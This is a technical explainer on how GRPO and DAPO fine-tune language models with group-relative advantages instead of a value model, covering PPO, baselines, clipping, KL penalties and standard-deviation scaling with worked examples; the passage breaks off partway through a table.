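# GRPO and DAPO: training language models with group-relative advantages instead of a value model

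## Policy gradients, value models and PPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO) are reinforcement-learning methods for fine-tuning language models. Developers use them mainly to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The training problems, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests, have answers that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO, in 2025.

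Both methods are based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. For a language model, PPO trains two networks together: the language model itself and a value model, or critic, which predicts how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO and DAPO keep nearly everything in PPO except the value model, and instead score each answer against other answers to the same prompt. After DeepSeek's R1 model reached strong reasoning results this way in 2025, open-source projects largely abandoned value models, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), though interest in them has since revived.

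### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Only the choice of token is random, because the chosen token is then added to the end of the text.

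A response is one complete answer, sampled token by token until the model emits an end marker. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

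Each response receives a single reward $R$, at the end. With a verifiable reward, an automatic check gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The success rate $p$ of a prompt is the probability that the current policy answers it correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, $p$ is also the expected reward for that prompt. Training adjusts the policy to raise $J(\theta)$, the expected reward over the training prompts.

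Ordinary calculus does not get there directly. The checker is a program with no useful derivative, and nobody can sum over every possible response. The way round is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

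REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the average with a few sampled responses. For each response, it finds the change in the weights that would make each token more likely, then takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. This makes correct responses more likely, while wrong responses with a reward of zero contribute nothing to the update.

### Subtracting a baseline

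REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate from any one batch can be far off because it depends on which responses the policy happened to sample. The original algorithm already included a remedy, which is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference level of reward, from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Williams's expansion of the name REINFORCE, in which "offset reinforcement" stands for this difference.

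If $b$ does not depend on the response, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The term it adds averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so a uniform push on every response has no net effect.

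A small example shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a policy has a single weight and is equally likely to choose a right answer, with reward 1, or a wrong one, with reward 0. Suppose also that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $+\tfrac12$ for the right answer and $-\tfrac12$ for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a sample yields a gradient of $\tfrac12$ or 0, which averages $\tfrac14$. With a baseline of $\tfrac12$, the right answer yields $(1-\tfrac12)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ and the wrong one yields $(0-\tfrac12)\cdot(-\tfrac12) = \tfrac14$. The noise is gone, and wrong answers now contribute to the gradient too. A baseline of 2 would keep the same average, but the right answer would yield $-\tfrac12$ and the wrong one 1, which is noisier than using no baseline. So the baseline has to be a reasonable estimate of the reward. With the billions of weights in a real policy, some noise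 always remains.

The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response or token did than the baseline. Training raises the probability of responses or tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Lambert notes that the simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch or a running average over recent batches.

### The value model and generalized advantage estimation

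An average over the whole batch ignores the difference between easy and hard prompts. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the batch average is 0.5, and a correct answer to an easy prompt gets the same advantage as a correct answer to a hard one. Subtracting this average also gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including tokens in a false start that the model later abandoned.

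*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes this credit assignment problem as a central difficulty of reinforcement learning. The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. Wei and colleagues show that when the only reward is a single bounded one at the end of the episode, the upper bound on the variance of a plain REINFORCE gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions.

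A value model addresses both problems. It is a second network, with weights $\phi$, that takes the prompt and a partly written response and outputs $V_\phi(x, y_{<t})$, an estimate of the expected final reward if the current policy completes the response. Using the partial response doesn't bias the gradient, because the zero-average argument holds for any baseline that depends only on what came before the current token.

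*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a value model is trained for language models. The value model makes a prediction at every position in one pass over a finished response. Training then reduces the squared difference between those predictions and a target computed from the rewards received. This training has to continue for as long as the policy changes, because a better policy has a higher expected reward from the same partial response.

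With predictions at every position, each token can have its own advantage. Define $\delta_t$ as the change in the predicted reward when token $t$ joins the text. For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the later prediction:

$$\delta_t = V_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = R - V_\phi(x, y_{<T}).$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of that 2015 paper, adds up these changes from token $t$ onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each step:

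$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

(The general formula also discounts later rewards. Language-model training usually leaves the final reward undiscounted, and the formula here does the same.)

For a three-token response that turns out to be correct, the value model might predict 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.8 after the first token and 0.6 after the second.

| Token | Prediction before it | $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
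|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.47 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies as much as possible on the value model's predictions, which is called bootstrapping. The predicted reward fell after the second token, so training lowers that token's probability even though the answer was correct. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V_\phi(x, y_{<t})$. The value model then serves only as a baseline, and training raises the second token's probability.

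The better treatment of the second token depends on how much one trusts the value model. A low $\lambda$ gives precise credit with little noise if the model's predictions are accurate, but it biases the gradient if they are wrong. Setting $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias, however poor the predictions are. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because noise averages out with more samples, while a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

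Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a companion to the book, gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common setting for language models. The final reward then enters the advantage of token $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, which is only 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end. This decay is part of why value models at first failed on long answers.

### Using one batch several times: the probability ratio and PPO

The gradient formula assumes that the current policy generated the responses, so strictly, each batch should be discarded after one update. This is wasteful because sampling is slow. Each token in a response depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time, even on parallel hardware. In Wei and colleagues' GRPO runs with command-line agents, generation took about 80% of the estimated GPU time.

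So PPO gets several updates out of each batch. Developers split the batch into smaller minibatches with one update per minibatch, or go through the whole batch more than once, or do both. From the second update on, the policy in training is no longer the policy that wrote the responses. The probability ratio measures the difference at each token:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

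where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. If a token had a probability of 0.20 at sampling time and has 0.25 now, then $\rho_t = 1.25$. The present policy would produce this token a quarter more often than the old one did, so multiplying its advantage by 1.25 makes up for the shortfall in the sample. Statisticians know the trick as importance sampling.

At $\rho_t = 1$, the gradient of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ equals the ordinary policy gradient. As $\rho_t$ moves further from 1, the correction becomes unreliable. The per-token ratio corrects for the change in the token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the preceding text, and a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the update.

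In their 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without a limit on the ratio. They trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a limit, the average score was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended far below its random starting point. When the objective stopped rewarding changes in the ratio beyond 20%, the average was 0.82. Limits of 10% and 30% gave 0.76 and 0.70. The best alternative, a penalty on the overall difference between the old and new policies, reached 0.74.

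The limit works by clipping. With a clip bound $\varepsilon$ (0.2 in the best of those runs), PPO maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[ \min\!\left( \rho_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\right) \hat{A}_t \right) \right],$$

where $\operatorname{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. In one sentence: make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, but gain nothing further from a token once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. PPO uses the same $\varepsilon$ on both sides, while DAPO sets a lower bound $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and an upper bound $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ separately.

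The robotics tests are weak evidence for choosing $\varepsilon$ in a language model, since those policies had just two hidden layers of 64 units. Lambert's lecture gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range in language-model training. Lambert also notes that with a single update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO reduces to a plain policy gradient with GAE.

In each round of PPO, the current policy writes a batch of responses, the checker scores them, and the value model predicts the reward at every position. GAE turns the scores and predictions into advantages, which stay fixed for the rest of the round. Over several updates, each step trains the policy to increase the clipped objective and the value model to reduce its prediction error. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

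### Entropy, mean@k and pass@k

The 2017 version of PPO has an optional extra term in its objective, a bonus for entropy. Entropy is the average randomness of the policy's next-token choices. At one position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with the sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and training logs usually report its average over all positions. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two tokens are equally likely and all others impossible. The number matters because a policy learns only from responses it actually samples. After entropy collapse, a rapid fall towards zero, its answers to a prompt come out nearly identical, and there is little left to compare.

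Sampling also makes measured accuracy vary by chance, so evaluations draw several answers per problem. Mean@k, which Wei and colleagues call avg@k, is the average accuracy over $k$ sampled answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate $p$, mean@k has an expected value of $p$ for every $k$, whereas pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 16$, the expected mean@k is 10% and pass@k is about 81%.

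Two policies can score the same on one measure and differently on the other. For example, a policy that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a mean@16 of 50%, and so does a policy that solves every problem half the time. But pass@16 is 50% for the first policy and above 99.9% for the second. Training that only makes a policy more consistent can therefore raise mean@k while leaving pass@k unchanged or even lowering it.

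### What PPO costs for a language model

PPO came to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, most visibly in OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward in that pipeline came from a separate model trained on human preferences, together with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the language model. The pipeline therefore used four models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference copy. Lambert's lecture puts each at about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision, or 56 gigabytes in all before counting the extra memory that training needs. A verifiable reward removes the need for a reward model, since a short program can do the checking, but PPO still needs the value model.

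The value model also needs more memory than a frozen model of the same size because it is being trained. Besides each weight, memory has to hold a gradient and, with the widely used Adam optimizer, two running averages. Shen and colleagues argue that the value model must match the policy in capacity and so roughly doubles memory and computation. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) adds that moving the extra data off the GPU into ordinary memory replaces the shortage with slower transfers.

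When Besta and colleagues say that a value model doubles computation, they are referring to the training stage, when the updates are made. Generating responses doesn't require a value model, so where generation takes most of the GPU time, the total GPU time rises by far less than double.

The value model also doesn't have to be as large as the policy. Some implementations add a small output layer, called a value head, to the policy network and share the rest of the network between the two. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a single small value model did worse than a full-sized one, but that a pair with 1.7 billion weights each could guide a policy with 14 billion. Full-sized value models are still typical, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). GRPO is appealing because it replaces the value model altogether, sampling more responses to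 each prompt and using them instead.

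## How a group average replaces the value model

### Where GRPO came from

DeepSeek developed GRPO for a mathematics project. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a coding model with 7 billion weights, trained it further on mathematical web pages, fine-tuned it on worked solutions, and finished with reinforcement learning. They wanted to avoid PPO's value model in that last stage because it requires extra memory and compute. They were also concerned that it is hard to train well, because the reward arrives only at the last token while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

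GRPO replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues got these rewards from a reward model they had trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers, not directly from a checker. They note that group comparison suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. GRPO works the same way with verifiable rewards, since only the source of the score changes.

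The reinforcement-learning stage used about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose on both and on two Chinese benchmarks that the training questions did not cover.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
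| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples, but it did not improve pass@k. Shao and colleagues infer that GRPO made the policy more likely to give correct answers it could already find, but did little to improve its underlying ability. Their results show that a strong model can improve without a value model. They don't discuss a PPO run on the same data, so it is unclear whether the model would have improved more with a value model.

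### One round of GRPO

A round of GRPO has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the current policy as $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ and draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt $x$, sample a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the saved policy.
3. Score every response, which gives the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
4. Turn each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rewards of the whole group.
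5. Update the policy one or more times to increase the GRPO objective, then return to step 1.

The advantage in step 4 is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The objective in step 5 is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{1}{G\,T_i} \Big( \min\!\big( \rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \big) - \beta D_{i,t} \Big) \right].$$

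The expectation averages over prompts and the groups of responses that the saved policy produces. $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its token $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the clip bound. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy at that token, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

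GRPO keeps PPO's clipped term unchanged, but every token in a response has the same advantage, so $\hat{A}_i$ has no index $t$. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 responses, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and $\beta = 0.04$. It made only one update per round, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect on its results.

Take a group of eight with two correct responses and rewards of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantages are

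$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

The eight advantages sum to zero. If six responses were correct instead of two, each correct response would have an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73, so responses with the rarer outcome get the advantage of larger magnitude. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all eight advantages by the same factor, so subtracting the mean determines which responses become more likely.

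The mean of 0.25 replaces the value model's prediction at the start of the response, since both estimate the success rate $p$. The group mean needs no training and cannot lag behind the policy that wrote the responses, but it is noisy. If $p$ is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.15 for the mean of eight responses and about 0.05 for the mean of 64.

### The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline

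The group mean doesn't meet the condition that a baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to, because it includes that response's own reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which goes back to work by Kool and colleagues in 2019, does meet it. RLOO compares each response with the mean of the other $G-1$:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The two baselines turn out to be nearly equivalent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof. Write $\mu$ for the group mean. The total reward of the group is the response's own reward plus the reward of the others, $G\mu = R_i + (G-1)\, b_i$, and therefore

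$$R_i - \mu = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\, b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

For a correct response in the group of eight, one of the other seven responses is correct, so its leave-one-out advantage is $1 - \tfrac17 \approx 0.857$. Subtracting the group mean gives seven eighths of that, or 0.75. For a wrong response, two of the other seven are correct, so its leave-one-out advantage is $-\tfrac27$, and subtracting the group mean again gives seven eighths of that, or −0.25.

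Subtracting the group mean therefore gives a gradient that points in the right direction on average but is slightly too short, by 12.5% for $G = 8$ and 1.6% for $G = 64$. A small increase in the learning rate makes up for it. The difference disappears in full GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. The factor $(G-1)/G$ shrinks the advantages and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing RLOO's advantages gives exactly GRPO's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

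The equivalence covers only the baseline. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which RLOO doesn't do, and this changes how much weight different prompts get. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that removes both this division and the division by response length. Its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by the constant factor.

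### What the group average gives up

With a value model, PPO can give each token its own advantage. GRPO gives each response a single advantage, which *Le Critique* (2026) describes as a sequence-level advantage repeated across every token. Suppose one of the six wrong responses in the example makes its only mistake in the last line. Every token still gets −0.58, including those in the correct steps. If a correct response contains a pointless detour, the tokens in the detour get +1.73 like the rest.

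Over many responses, these misjudgments partly cancel. Suppose the eight responses are equally long, and both correct ones and two of the wrong ones open with the same useful step. The advantages on that step add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 \approx +2.31$, so training makes the step more likely even though half the responses that contain it failed. If only one response opens with the step, and that response fails, training makes the step less likely. Uniform credit therefore adds more noise than systematic error to the gradient. This noise is a problem in long responses, where many tokens get credit that depends on what happened elsewhere in the text.

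Shao and colleagues also tested a version that used a second type of reward model to score the end of each reasoning step. They normalized these scores across the group, then gave each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, this worked better than giving one reward per answer. The result suggests that giving every token in an answer the same credit hurts performance, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the step scores also carried information that a single score for the final answer lacks. Scoring steps also requires another trained network, which reduces the benefit of dropping the value model.

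GRPO also requires several responses per prompt. With $G = 1$, the group mean is the response's own reward, so the advantage is always zero. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, so 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts, whereas GRPO with groups of 64 covers 16. Even a large group is useless when all its responses receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

### DAPO's objective beside GRPO's

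DAPO keeps the group-relative advantage and changes most of what surrounds it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, published the method in March 2025, after their plain GRPO run on a model with 32 billion weights had fallen well short of the result DeepSeek reported for a model of that size. DAPO's objective is

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \min\!\big( \rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, \hat{A}_i \big) \right],$$

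$$\text{subject to } 0 < k < G,$$

where $k$ is the number of correct responses in the group.

| Term | GRPO | DAPO | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Reward minus group mean, divided by group standard deviation | The same | None |
| Clip range | $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ | $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | More room for unlikely tokens to gain probability |
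| Averaging | Over the tokens of each response, then over responses | Over all tokens in the group at once | Tokens in long responses count as much as tokens in short ones |
| Groups used | All | Only those with both correct and wrong responses | Every group contributes a gradient |
| KL penalty | $\beta D_{i,t}$ | None | The policy may move far from its starting point |

DAPO also changes the rewards, which does not show in the formula. Its checker gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a separate penalty lowers the reward of responses that run too long. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 does not change the advantages. With two correct responses out of eight, the mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

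Unlike DeepSeekMath, Yu and colleagues also started from a base model, which had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. They allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, 20 times DeepSeekMath's limit. Each round sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates from them. Because there are several updates per round, the clip bounds affect training, which they could not do in DeepSeekMath, where each round had only one update.

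### What the KL penalty restrains

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$\operatorname{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as the policy concentrates on responses to which the reference gives little probability.

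The penalty came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it kept the policy from drifting too far from the reference policy. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, so its scores are reliable only for similar text. A policy that drifts too far can produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, which keeps it out of the group comparison. For each token, GRPO estimates the divergence as

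$$D_{i,t} = r_{i,t} - \log r_{i,t} - 1, \qquad r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 in the reference to 0.4 in the policy, then $r = 0.5$ and $D \approx 0.19$. The estimate is never negative, and its average over many tokens sampled from the policy is correct.

Even so, its gradient is not the gradient of the divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to how training software differentiates the formula. A change in the weights affects both the probabilities in the formula and which responses the policy samples, but the software accounts only for the probabilities. The resulting gradient for one token, $(1 - r_{i,t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, still pulls the policy towards the reference. On average, though, it minimizes the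 forward divergence, $\operatorname{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, at each token, instead of the reverse divergence, $\operatorname{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which the penalty is meant to limit.

Shah and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with RLOO advantages. GRPO's version trained stably, but subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, was also stable and scored higher. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting GRPO's formula into the reward caused partial or complete collapse at all four values of $\beta$ they tried. In both stable versions, a smaller $\beta$ gave better scores, which raises the question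 of whether to have a penalty at all.

### Why DAPO and Dr. GRPO drop the penalty

Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker removes the original reason for the penalty, which was to keep responses close to text that the reward model could score accurately. A program that compares final answers is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy on every response. Yu and colleagues see no need for a term that holds the model close to its initial behavior, because a model moves far from that behavior as it learns to write long reasoning.

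These two papers don't test either argument directly. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero throughout, and Yu and colleagues leave the penalty out of their breakdown of how much each DAPO technique contributed to the improvement. Useful training also involves a lot of drift, but some of that drift may not be useful. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides more direct support. It reports that the developers removed the penalty because they found that it held back test performance in the later stages of training.

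### The case for a small penalty

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, gives the fullest defense of the penalty. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used DAPO's unequal clip bounds and group filtering, and added a penalty with a coefficient of $\beta = 0.0001$, 400 times smaller than DeepSeekMath's.

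Their main concern was entropy, which fell sharply early in training and stayed low in plain GRPO without a penalty. Adding the small penalty, raising the upper clip bound, and using an adjustable entropy bonus each slowed the fall. The team then combined the penalty with DAPO's clipping. Their entropy comparison tests the remedies separately, so it does not show how much the penalty adds when DAPO's clip bounds are already in use.

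The NVIDIA team also offers an explanation for the disagreement with DAPO. They note that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models, which have to change a great deal before they reason well. The team started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to write coherent reasoning, and such a model has more reasoning ability to lose if it drifts. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same comparison on a base model.

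*ReToolSQL* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, reports a similar result on entropy, with the penalty needed only at the start of training. Without a penalty, the entropy of a Gemma 4 E4B model fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A second run started with $\beta = 0.005$, lowered it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed it at step 80. Entropy did not collapse in that run, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had leveled off.

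A penalty can also help when the training data are old. Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, generating responses while updating the policy, so the policy learned from responses that its earlier versions wrote. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty. With $\beta = 0.005$, both GRPO's version of the penalty and the log ratio in the reward kept them stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were rare. However, its penalty measured the distance to the policy that had just sampled the data, so it limited how far the policy moved within a round, much as clipping does. The result is therefore little evidence about the value of a fixed reference.

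A stronger penalty does not always make training more stable. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a run with DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04 produced very long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps, while a run with 0.001 stayed stable. The run with the smaller value also scored slightly higher on three of four measures. This is thin evidence because there was only one run at each setting, but it fits the results of Shah and colleagues on smaller values of $\beta$.

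Part of the difficulty is that the reference goes out of date. The NVIDIA team found that as training went on, the penalty could dominate the objective and shrink the updates, which resembles the problem Skywork's developers reported. The team kept the penalty but periodically replaced $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. When scores on programming problems dropped sharply in the first stage of training, such a reset restored progress. It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new reference and how much from the restarted optimizer.

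DeepSeekMath's algorithm already had an outer loop that set the reference to the current policy at the start of each iteration. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison between resetting the reference and weakening the penalty. Shrinking $\beta$ during training did clearly better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference did better still. But those runs used a learned reward model, so part of the benefit may have come from keeping the policy where the reward model was accurate, which is not a concern with a checker.

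## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean only scales the training objective by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, changes the objective more substantively, because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt and so affects how much each prompt counts in the batch.

### How large an update each prompt gets

With rewards of 0 and 1 and $k$ correct responses, the group mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

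$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each response has its own gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which points in the direction that makes that response more likely. Call it $s_i$, and write $\bar{s}_+$ for its average over the $k$ correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ for its average over the $G-k$ wrong ones. The prompt's update $g$ is the average of $\hat{A}_i s_i$ over the group. (This leaves out the KL penalty and the division by response length, and it describes the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is 1.)

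With centering alone, each correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one $-k/G$, so

$$g_{\text{centered}} = \frac{1}{G}\left[ k \cdot \frac{G-k}{G}\, \bar{s}_+ - (G-k) \cdot \frac{k}{G}\, \bar{s}_- \right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma^2 (\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

Dividing every advantage by $\sigma$ removes one factor:

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

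Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and any number of weights. The difference in parentheses points from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, and $\sigma$ sets how far the update goes in that direction. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives a similar form for later updates on the same batch, where GRPO's clipped objective equals $\sigma$ times the gap between the average clipped ratios of correct and wrong responses.

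Groups of eight with five, six or seven correct responses have the same update sizes as those with three, two or one, respectively.

| Correct responses $k$ | Advantage of a correct response (GRPO) | Advantage of a wrong response (GRPO) | Update size with division, $\sigma$ | Update size without division, $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
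| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

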